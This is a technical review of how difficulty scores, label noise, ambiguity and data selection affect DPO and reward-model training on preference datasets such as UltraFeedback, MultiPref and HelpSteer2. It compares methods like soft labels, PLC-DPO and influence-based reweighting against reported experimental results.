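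Individual examples' ranks can be uncertain even when the overall order is stable. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained small image classifiers 40 times and compared the difficulty scores. When they averaged each score over five runs and repeated this with five others, the typical example moved by 3% to 10% of the length of the ranking. When they split the data into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of the examples switched halves. Harder examples generally varied more from run to run, and those are the ones a developer is most likely to delete.

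If preference data behaved the same way, between 3,000 and 12,000 of UltraFeedback's pairs would change sides in such a split. The real number could be lower, because DPO runs all start from the same SFT model, while the image classifiers started from random parameters. It could also be higher, because the usual validation loss averages three runs instead of five. A cautious developer could delete only the pairs whose loss is high in all three runs.

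Some apparent instability comes from the measurement itself. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a task's difficulty depends on how often the model solves it in 32 attempts. The study compares sets of tasks by their Jaccard similarity, the number of tasks in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.751 between models from different training runs and only 0.798 between two tests of the same model, so about four-fifths of the disagreement between runs appeared without any new training. Margins of preference pairs largely avoid this problem because the responses are fixed and the model's probability for a given response doesn't depend on a random sample. Differences in margins between training runs therefore come mostly from training.

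The choice of scoring model also matters. Gao and colleagues found that pairs easy for a small model are usually easy for a larger one, and that pairs hard for a large model are usually hard for a smaller one. But for training a 7B model, a 3B model's ranking worked slightly less well than the 7B model's own. Qi and colleagues tried three scoring models from different families and got reward models of similar accuracy, between 74.9% and 75.9%. They infer that the three rankings largely agree, but they didn't compare the rankings directly, and different selections can lead to similar results. In Kwok and colleagues' image experiments, most examples' scores depended on the type of model.

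### What a high score can mean

Suppose four pairs each have a held-out margin of −1, and therefore a validation loss of 1.31. They could still need completely different treatment.

| Kind of pair | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but subtle | The franker answer to the novelist marked as chosen, in a dataset where warm answers usually win | Keep it |
| A toss-up | Two equally good birthday messages | Drop it or give it less weight |
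| Mislabeled | "Impis" marked as chosen when the summary doesn't give the name | Swap the responses or delete the pair |
| Beyond the model | Two translations into a language that the model barely knows | Save it for a stronger model |

The size of the loss helps a little in working out why a pair is difficult. A loss near 0.69 means that the model scores the two responses about equally, which can happen when they are about equally good or when the model can't do the task. A much higher loss means that the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. This can happen when the label is wrong, but also when the label is correct and goes against the model's usual behavior. A weak model can also have a high loss on a task it can't do.

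Gao and colleagues used validation losses from Mistral-7B to rank a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and looked at pairs from three points in the ranking. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response was written in a childish voice, with stage directions such as giggling and bouncing. Around the 60th percentile, where the model's performance began to decline in training, the labels were correct but the tasks were hard, such as a sum with a 15-digit number and a translation from Japanese into Filipino.

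Gao and colleagues considered two of the three hardest pairs mislabeled. In one, the user asked for punctuation, and the chosen response added an unrequested description of the Alaskan coast. In the other, the user asked a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets. The chosen response expressed excitement about the tournament but didn't pick an option, while the rejected response was "Yes."

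Nine pairs are too few to show how common each kind is, but they suggest what the extreme scores were measuring. The World Cup response has the same childish voice as the rejected responses in the easiest pairs. The scoring models had apparently learned that responses in this voice are rejected, so they ranked the easiest pairs correctly and the World Cup pair wrongly, both by a wide margin. If the dataset had favored the childish voice throughout, the World Cup pair would have looked easy.

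A pair with a high score isn't necessarily hard for a model to learn. Deng and colleagues trained separate models on the pairs with the most positive, most negative and near-zero margins. The loss fell about as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, although the resulting models behaved in opposite ways. On the pairs near zero, the loss leveled off at a higher value. A likely explanation is that the most negative pairs share a simple pattern, such as preferring the worse response, which a model can learn as easily as its reverse. Pairs near zero may have no common pattern, or one too subtle for the model to find.

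## Telling ambiguous pairs from mislabeled ones

An ambiguous pair and a mislabeled pair can have the same difficulty score, but they harm training in different ways, and a remedy that works for one can be useless or harmful for the other.

### What each kind does to the margin

Suppose 60% of informed people prefer the first of two birthday messages. The right implicit margin is the value at which the model's probability for that message is also 60%:

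$$m^*=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

Training can reach this margin only if the data contains the disagreement. If 100 people label the pair, 60 labels push the margin up and 40 push it down. At a margin of 0.41, each of the 60 labels has a gradient weight of 0.4 and each of the 40 has a weight of 0.6. The total push is then 24 in each direction, so the margin stops changing.

Many datasets keep only one label per pair, often the majority's. At a margin of 0.41, that label still has a weight of 0.4 and no opposing label offsets it, so training keeps increasing the margin and the model becomes nearly certain about a matter of taste. Opposing votes can still balance across many similar pairs if each pair carries one random person's vote, but majority voting removes that balance too.

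A reversed label on a clear pair is a different problem from ambiguity. Suppose 95% of people prefer the frank answer to the novelist, and the model has learned that preference rate, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94. Reversing the correct label then raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.05 to 0.95, making it 19 times as large.

| Share who prefer the more popular response | Right margin | Weight with the majority's label | Weight with the label reversed | Ratio |
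|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |

One reversed label therefore offsets 19 correct ones on equally clear pairs. It hardly matters which birthday message is marked as chosen, and the harm comes from treating either choice as certain.

### How common each kind is

Datasets with several annotators per pair give the best figures on disagreement. Michael Zhang, Zhilin Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two of them in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In 39% of these pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. The figure was 24% for HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and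 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, so disagreement measured on that release will be lower.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes. A pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
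| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. Only the last row comes close to mislabeling, because some annotators may have missed an error that others noticed. Multiplying that row's figures by the share of disputed pairs gives about 5% of MultiPref and 6% of HelpSteer2. These are rough estimates from small samples, and they leave out errors that every annotator missed.

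Audits that use reward models produce much higher numbers. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open DPO datasets with the reward model FsfairX. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. This was rarer in the fifth, a coding dataset whose creators had inserted bugs into the rejected answers.

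The 20–30% figure is not an error rate. UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary, and the reward gaps in HelpSteer2 cluster around zero. Reward models also make many mistakes. Michael Zhang and colleagues found that a strong one with 27 billion parameters matched individual MultiPref annotators only 65% of the time. FsfairX was trained on UltraFeedback, so it may have learned some of that dataset's errors instead of exposing them. Djuhera and colleagues rescored two datasets with another reward model and got a similar spread of gaps, but that doesn't show that the two models disagreed with the labels on the same pairs.

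An older estimate, that 20–40% of preference labels are "noisy", also counts differences of taste together with mistakes, because it is based on how often one source of labels disagreed with another. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiled the estimate from earlier papers. Its figure for human labels, 19–37%, comes from a 2023 study of MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Its other figures, some of which reach about 41%, are for AI judges and reward models.

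### How much random error training tolerates

If a share $\eta$ of labels flips at random, a preference held by a fraction $p$ of people appears in the data as

$$q=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)$$

If 95% of labels favor the better response, flipping 30% of labels at random lowers that share to 68% and the fitted margin from 2.94 to 0.75. The better response still scores higher, as it does for any error rate below one half, so random errors should make a model less certain long before they make it prefer the worse response.

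*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, although their confidence fell. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% even improved calibration, shrinking the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

Language models trained with DPO are more sensitive to wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's rankings as the truth, so that they knew which labels were wrong. They corrupted 5–50% of the labels, trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO, and measured how often its answers beat the SFT model's. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but made the model worse at 50%, where the labels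 contain no information.

They corrupted the labels in three ways: flipping them at random, flipping them more often for close pairs, and adding random error to the reward scores. When the corruption rate was the same, all three did about the same damage. By the arithmetic above, random flips should have done the most damage, because they reverse more of the clear pairs. This may be because both responses in every pair came from the same model, so few pairs may have been clear.

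Stronger regularization didn't help. Raising $\beta$ didn't reduce the damage, and increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results much worse. Filtering out low-confidence labels did help against some types of noise.

*ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-resistant version of DPO, describes the standard assumption in this field as random label flips that are equally likely for every pair. But real errors often follow a pattern. If annotators consistently mistake flattery for helpfulness, similar pairs have no correct labels to counteract the errors, which can distort training even when the overall error rate is low.

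### Four tests

| Test | Sign of an ambiguous pair | Sign of a mislabeled pair | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated human labels | The votes split | The votes go against the label | Too few votes, or a mistake that people share |
| Several reward models | They disagree, or all give a small gap | All contradict the label by a wide gap | Shared training data |
| Influence on a trusted target set | A score near zero | A strongly negative score | Correct pairs that teach something else |
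| Retraining with labels swapped | Little change | A better model than after keeping or deleting the pairs | Groups that mix good and bad labels |

**Repeated human labels** are the most direct test, but a handful of votes is weak evidence about any one pair. Four annotators will disagree 19% of the time on a pair where 95% of people prefer the same response, and will be unanimous 16% of the time on a pair where only 60% do. Annotators can also all be wrong, especially about factual errors that take effort to find. It helps to have them check each response against the dataset's written standard, and to let them answer "tie", as annotators did in a review of 100 pairs flagged by influence scores.

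**Reward models** cost less, but a small gap between their scores did not reliably identify ambiguous pairs when Michael Zhang and colleagues tested it. They used the models to distinguish pairs that strongly divided annotators from pairs on which annotators agreed. Every ordinary reward model they tried had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. These models had learned to pick a winner even when annotators disagreed.

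They did better with reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for responses $A$ and $B$, and treats a pair as disputed when

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda\,(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

is low, with $\lambda$ tuned on separate data. This raised the AUC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred response. A version that predicts the full distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. This is still too weak to judge single pairs.

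Checking labels against several reward models should help, because a confident contradiction by all of them is stronger evidence of a wrong label than a contradiction by one. But models trained on the same public datasets may share mistakes. Disagreement between labels and outside scores also doesn't reveal its cause. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compares UltraFeedback's labels with separate quality scores and reports that Llama-3-8B learned less from the pairs where the two matched poorly, but those pairs could be mislabeled, ambiguous or both.

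**Influence on a trusted target set** can make a difference of taste look like an error. If one person who dislikes long answers labeled the whole target set, a disputed pair whose chosen response is longer will look mislabeled.

**Retraining with swapped labels** compares models trained on three versions of the dataset: one with the original labels, one without the suspect pairs, and one with the suspect pairs' labels reversed. If the original labels were wrong, the third model should be best. This test can only assess the suspect pairs as a group. If a share $e$ of the group's labels is wrong, swapping them all leaves a share $1-e$ wrong, so swapping reduces the number of errors only when more than half the labels were wrong. This may be why swapping the labels of the hardest 40% of a dataset failed in an experiment covered in the next section.

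An improvement after swapping labels doesn't prove that the labels were mistakes. In the OLMo 2 experiment, swapping reduced harmful responses by 78%, but it imposed a different standard from the dataset's, which was helpfulness. GPT-4o had chosen many of the swapped labels correctly by that original standard.

### Deleting and relabeling

Deleting a mixed group of pairs is safer than swapping their labels, because deletion adds no new errors. Suppose a reviewer flags 1,000 pairs and 450 of them are mislabeled. Swapping all the labels would fix those 450 but make the other 550 wrong. Deleting all the flagged pairs would remove the 450 errors, along with 550 good pairs.

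Djuhera and colleagues tried two ways of filtering HelpSteer3, a newer human-labeled dataset, and trained two models on the results. Keeping only the pairs whose label agreed with the reward model raised average benchmark scores by 0.72 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.37 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Keeping only the pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered them by 1.08 and 0.67. They conclude that the order of the two responses is a more useful signal than the size of the gap, which would make close pairs worth keeping. But the filter for wide gaps removed 60% of the data, probably far more than the other filter, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference. The comparison also had no baseline in which pairs were removed at random, and the gains are small.

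They also built UltraMix, a mixture drawn from all five datasets that is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. It raised the average score from 53.96 to 56.04 for Llama and from 59.56 to 62.05 for Qwen. But they also filtered its prompts by quality and rebalanced its task types, so these gains don't isolate the effect of removing the contradicted labels.

Relabeling a whole dataset with a language model can replace one set of disagreements with another. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge about 155,000 pairs from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. Its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. Reward models trained on 110,000 of its labels did worse than those trained on 45,000 human labels.

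### Soft labels

A soft label gives the model a probability to match instead of a winner. If a fraction $q$ of people prefer the response marked as chosen, the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\text{soft}}=-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=q$, so training on the birthday pair stops at a margin of 0.41. Soft labels work well for ambiguous pairs, but they can't correct a label that everyone copied from the same mistaken source.

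They also need an estimate of $q$ for each pair. A common shortcut, cDPO (label smoothing), uses one value for the whole dataset. With $q$ at 0.9, training pulls every margin toward 2.2, which is too high for the birthday messages and too low for a pair with an objectively correct answer. In the PLC-DPO experiments described below, cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons on UltraFeedback.

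Training on real votes also has a limited effect. When Michael Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on every MultiPref annotator's label instead of the majority label, its average confidence on pairs where people agreed fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The model became less certain in general but no better at recognizing disputed pairs.

### Posterior correction

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, adjust each pair's loss during training according to whether its label looks correct, reversed or uninformative. They call these states clean, flip and tie. The evidence is the pair's own implicit margin, measured against a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of recent margins:

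$$z=\frac{m-\mu}{s}$$

Each state gets a score from $z$, a starting weight $\pi$ and a temperature $\tau$:

$$\ell_{\text{clean}}=\log\pi_{\text{clean}}+\frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad \ell_{\text{flip}}=\log\pi_{\text{flip}}-\frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad \ell_{\text{tie}}=\log\pi_{\text{tie}}-\frac{|z|}{\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one gives three weights, which mix three losses:

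$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}=q_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]+q_{\text{flip}}\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big]+q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The clean loss is ordinary DPO, the flip loss trains on the reversed label, and the tie loss pulls the margin toward zero. Training starts with plain DPO and adds the correction later, mostly for pairs where one state clearly dominates. The method reuses numbers that DPO already calculates, so it adds almost no running time.

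With equal starting weights and temperatures of 1, a pair at $z=-2$ gets a flip weight of 0.96. The tie weight can never be the largest, and even at $z=0$ all three weights are one third. If the running mean of the margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of +1 has $z=-1$ and a flip weight of 0.79, even though the model ranks it as labeled. Unequal starting weights can offset this, but the formula makes it easier to call a pair reversed than to call it a tie.

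Cho and colleagues randomly flipped labels in UltraFeedback and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows win rates on Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, against a model trained with DPO on the unaltered labels.

| Method | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO (clean and flip states only) | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
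| Dr.DPO (a loss designed to resist unreliable pairs) | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |

On the Vicuna questions, PLC-DPO kept its lead over DPO with 30% of the labels flipped. The rise in its win rate at 20% is probably chance, since a larger model's win rate on these questions had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training runs. PLC-DPO also did best on Vicuna. With no flipped labels, the same small model lost to DPO on MT-Bench (a 42.5% win rate) and HH-RLHF (45.8%).

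Most of these experiments used a reward model as the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the Vicuna questions, PLC-DPO's win rate was 61%, compared with 77% with the reward model as judge. The method still came out ahead, but much of its apparent advantage depended on the judge.

Tests on two other datasets compared each method with DPO trained on the same labels. PLC-DPO's average win rate was about 50% with the original labels, and rose to 72.3% and 69.5% with 30% of them flipped. This suggests that correction is worth using when there are many random errors, but makes little difference when there are few.

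To test ambiguity, the researchers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%. But the individual weights hardly separate ties from errors. On average, an added tie raised the tie weight from 0.084 to 0.094 and the flip weight from 0.127 to 0.194, so the flip weight detected ties better, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.62 for the tie weight. In MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.090 for disputed ones. The difference is statistically reliable but far too small to sort pairs by.

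Removing the tie state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%, so most of the benefit seems to come from reversing labels. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the flip weight identified the flipped ones with an AUC of 0.73, which supports Cho and colleagues' warning against treating the weights as an audit of a dataset. Because the weights come from the model being trained, the model can also reinforce its own mistakes by reversing correct labels it hasn't learned yet. A longer initial period of plain DPO barely changed detection, which is some evidence that this problem isn't severe.

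### Reweighting without a diagnosis

Driss and colleagues skip the question of why a pair is bad and learn how much weight it deserves. They train a reward model for a stretch, then calculate how a small change in each pair's weight $w_i$ during that stretch would have changed the loss $L_T$ on a trusted target set. In its basic form, the update with step size $a$ is

$$w_i\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;w_i-a\,\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial w_i}\Big)$$

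The negative of this derivative serves as an influence score. It comes from real training steps, so it doesn't need the inverse Hessian. Repeated updates also let each pair's weight adjust to the others.

The training data combined Arena votes with 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. Adding the flagged pairs made an ordinary reward model worse, particularly when there were few human votes to dilute them. Learned weights restored performance in almost every case.

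Learned weights also made synthetic labels more useful. With equal weights, adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human labels made results worse. With learned weights, the combination did best. A judge that agrees with people only 68% of the time can evidently still add information if something limits the effect of its worst labels.

The largest improvement was on science, math and coding pairs labeled by experts or checked against correct answers. A reward model trained on Arena votes with equal weights had a loss of 0.663 on these pairs, barely better than the 0.693 from giving both responses the same score. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. In a separate comparison, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best of three methods that keep only the highest-scoring pairs. When those methods kept only a small part of the data, the pairs they kept tended to have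 longer chosen responses.

A developer with expert labels could also just train on them. For every budget tested, reserving 250 expert pairs as the target set and training on the rest worked best. The weights don't have to be relearned for each model, since weights from a reward model with half a billion parameters also improved reward models with up to 7 billion.

The weights can't be negative, so this method can remove a reversed label's influence but can't correct the label. A weight near zero could mean that a pair is mislabeled, ambiguous or irrelevant to the target. The experiments also cover only reward models, not the behavior of language models trained with them.

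### Whose standard the auditor applies

Critics of automated auditing object that a reward model imposes its own biases on the data. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar pairs, each labeled by one person, and 60 labels favor short answers while 40 favor long ones. Training on all of them gives the right margin of 0.41. But if an auditor that scores short answers higher deletes every pair whose label contradicts its scores, only the 60 labels favoring short answers remain. Nothing then limits the margin, so training turns a mild majority preference into a rule. Swapping the 40 labels would be worse than deleting them, because it would add 40 more labels favoring short answers.

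Deleting all the close pairs, regardless of their labels, avoids this bias. But it also removes most of what a model could learn about length from the dataset, and it relies on reward gaps, which are a poor way to find disputed pairs.

The bias can affect safety. In MultiPref, Michael Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner in 74% of disputed pairs, about as often as in pairs where annotators agreed. When people disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. An auditor with this bias would mark many labels that favor refusal as errors, and deleting those pairs would teach the model to comply more often.

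The objection is weak when a response is factually wrong or ignores an explicit instruction, because no minority view is at stake. The developer's own policy can also settle some disputes. For example, a developer might decide that the model should refuse whenever any reasonable user thinks it should. A label that favors compliance can then be an error even if three of four annotators chose it. Questions of taste have no such standard, and keeping the individual votes preserves more information than any correction to a single label.

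## What happens when easy, middling or hard pairs are removed

A developer can check whether a difficulty score is useful by training a model on pairs selected with it and testing the result. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, and their recommendations differ. Some keep the easy pairs and delete the hard ones, while one keeps only the hardest tenth. Others combine scores or choose pairs with a middling gap between the two responses.

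Comparing the results with training on the full dataset shows whether the selection helps or hurts overall, and comparing them with training on a random subset of the same size separates the effect of the score from the effect of using less data. The second comparison matters because a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps and less drift from the SFT model. Not every study includes both comparisons.

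Most of the studies use AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge, usually a version of GPT-4, compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of questions on which the judge prefers the model's answer. Judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this. Arena-Hard is a similar test that compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. With 805 questions, a win rate near 20% is uncertain by almost three percentage points in either direction, so a difference of one or two points in a single experiment could be due to chance.

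### Keeping the easier half

Gao and colleagues ranked the pairs in two datasets, UltraFeedback and the Argilla set of about 7,000 pairs, by validation loss. They took four SFT models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and trained each with DPO in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easiest to hardest, and on only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of the Argilla set) in random order. They ran everything with three random seeds and used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge.

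Training on the easy pairs alone gave better models in both datasets and all four model families. In UltraFeedback, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points overall. Sorted and shuffled easy pairs gave similar results, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order. The researchers tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the other two versions, so the comparison doesn't unfairly favor the selection.

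The better-known gains of 9–16% come from a second experiment, which used only UltraFeedback. Its models trained on the easiest half of the pairs, in order from easiest to hardest, and GPT-4 judges evaluated them.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
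| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The 9–16% gains are in percentage points of raw win rate. Controlling for length reduces them to 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, which are still large. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The figures for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper, whereas Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own runs. They chose to keep half the data based on the first experiment, which used the same 805 questions. They also didn't train on a random half, so the table can't show how much of the effect comes from choosing easy pairs and how much from training on fewer pairs.

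Deleting the hard pairs lowered math scores. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Mistral model scored 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after DPO on all pairs and 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the score fell because many math pairs are hard and were therefore removed, and because the model often gave correct answers in a chatty style that the automatic grader didn't accept. The Llama model lost about 6 points compared with ordinary DPO, and the Qwen and Gemma models lost less.

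In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For Llama-3-8B, the selection again raised the raw win rate, from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. For Mistral-7B, the raw rate rose by less than a point and the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. On an already instruction-tuned Llama model, the selection produced a raw win rate of only 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary DPO. A drop that large looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the data. These results make a gain anywhere near 9–16 points doubtful after controlling for length.

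### Why the hard pairs did harm

Gao and colleagues concluded that label errors were not the main reason the hardest pairs hurt performance. When they swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla set and again trained Mistral-7B from easy to hard, performance dropped as before.

The test is too coarse to support that conclusion, because swapping a whole group's labels helps only if more than half of them were wrong. Judging by the few pairs the researchers inspected, the labels appear to be a mix of correct and wrong, so swapping only the hardest few percent would have been more informative. The decline was also steeper in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabeled pairs, than in the cleaner Argilla set.

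Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They swapped only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM judged wrong, then trained on the whole dataset. The length-controlled win rate rose by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. If label errors explained most of the harm, correcting them should have raised the win rate more, unless ArmoRM missed most of the errors or introduced many of its own.

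Gao and colleagues also considered whether a distribution shift caused the decline. Hard pairs might differ so much from easy ones that the model forgets what it learned earlier when training moves from one kind to the other. They filled part of every batch with random pairs and the rest with pairs in order of difficulty, so that the model kept seeing both kinds, but this didn't help. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither reduced nor delayed the decline.

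The remaining explanation, which they preferred, was that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the sorted Argilla pairs, with ten runs per size, and fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used. The fitted win rate peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

The pattern fits the capacity explanation and is hard to reconcile with the idea that hard pairs are mislabeled, because a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size. However, a larger model might be harmed less by mislabeled pairs without learning anything from them. The evidence covers only one model family and one small dataset, and fitting a parabola produces a precise-looking peak even if the underlying curve is nearly flat. If the figures hold, a cutoff tuned on the 3B model would discard about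 a sixth of the dataset, pairs that still help the 14B model.

### Easy pairs by an outside score

Gao and colleagues call a pair easy when a model trained on similar data ranks it as labeled. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues instead call a pair easy when one response is much better than the other. To measure that difference without the errors of an ordinary reward model, they assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth.

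Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially with smaller base models. This held for reward models, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

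The advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy, which is the more useful finding because no developer has an oracle. The effect was stronger in small models, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for the three Qwen sizes. But the two studies don't directly confirm each other, because selecting for a large reward gap picks different pairs than selecting for a low validation loss. Reward gaps hardly predicted validation loss in Gao and colleagues' data.

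Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a statistical reason for preferring pairs with a large reward gap between the two responses. A reward model trains on a limited sample of labels, so the loss it minimizes differs from the loss it would have on unlimited data. They show that the expected square of this difference is smaller when the reward gaps are larger and more consistent. If 98% of people prefer one response, a single label nearly always matches the majority's view, but with a 60% majority, 40% of labels go against it.

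In one study, researchers filtered preference data by reward gap and trained reward models based on three open models. The filtered data gave higher calibrated accuracy and better results when the reward models were used to tune language models. The researchers report the same conclusion for DPO. After filtering, though, the sample represents only the clear cases, and a more accurate estimate of the loss on those doesn't guarantee good judgment on close ones.

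### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed implicit margins, calculated with an existing Llama-3-8B model and its SFT version. They used four datasets: SHP, which contains human preferences, and Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, which have synthetic labels. They used each selection to train a reward model from Gemma-2-2B and, separately, a language model from Tulu 3, an 8B SFT model. They measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known answers, and evaluated the language models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

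| Dataset (number of pairs) | RewardBench accuracy: hardest 10% / random 10% / all | Length-controlled win rate after DPO: hardest 10% / random 10% / all |
|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000) | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 |

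The hardest tenth did better than a random tenth in every row and on both measures. For the language models, the advantage was only 0.8 to 2.0 points, including differences in raw win rate. Each of those differences could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction.

The evidence that the selected 10% of the data beats the full datasets is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Qi and colleagues report wins in over 67.5% of cases, but their tables show wins in 18 of 28 comparisons (64%): 11 of 20 for reward models, counting each RewardBench category and the total, and 7 of 8 for DPO. For overall reward-model accuracy, the selected data won only on SHP. In DPO, even a random 10% beat the full dataset in half of the comparisons, so some of the gain over the full set had nothing to do with difficulty.

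The averages also don't show a trade-off between chat and reasoning. On Skywork, the selection scored 77.9% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, compared with 64.3% for a random tenth and 68.9% for the full set. On reasoning, it scored 61.4%, compared with 63.4% for the random tenth and 83.5% for the full set. The hardest tenth did worse than a random tenth on reasoning in three of the four datasets. Someone who needs a reward model for math or code would be better off using all the pairs.

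Qi and colleagues' selection favors long responses, so they checked whether length alone explained the improvement. Training on the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave 73.0% accuracy, so length could account for about a quarter of the improvement over a random tenth. Adjusting the margins for length before ranking lowered the selection's accuracy to 74.2%.

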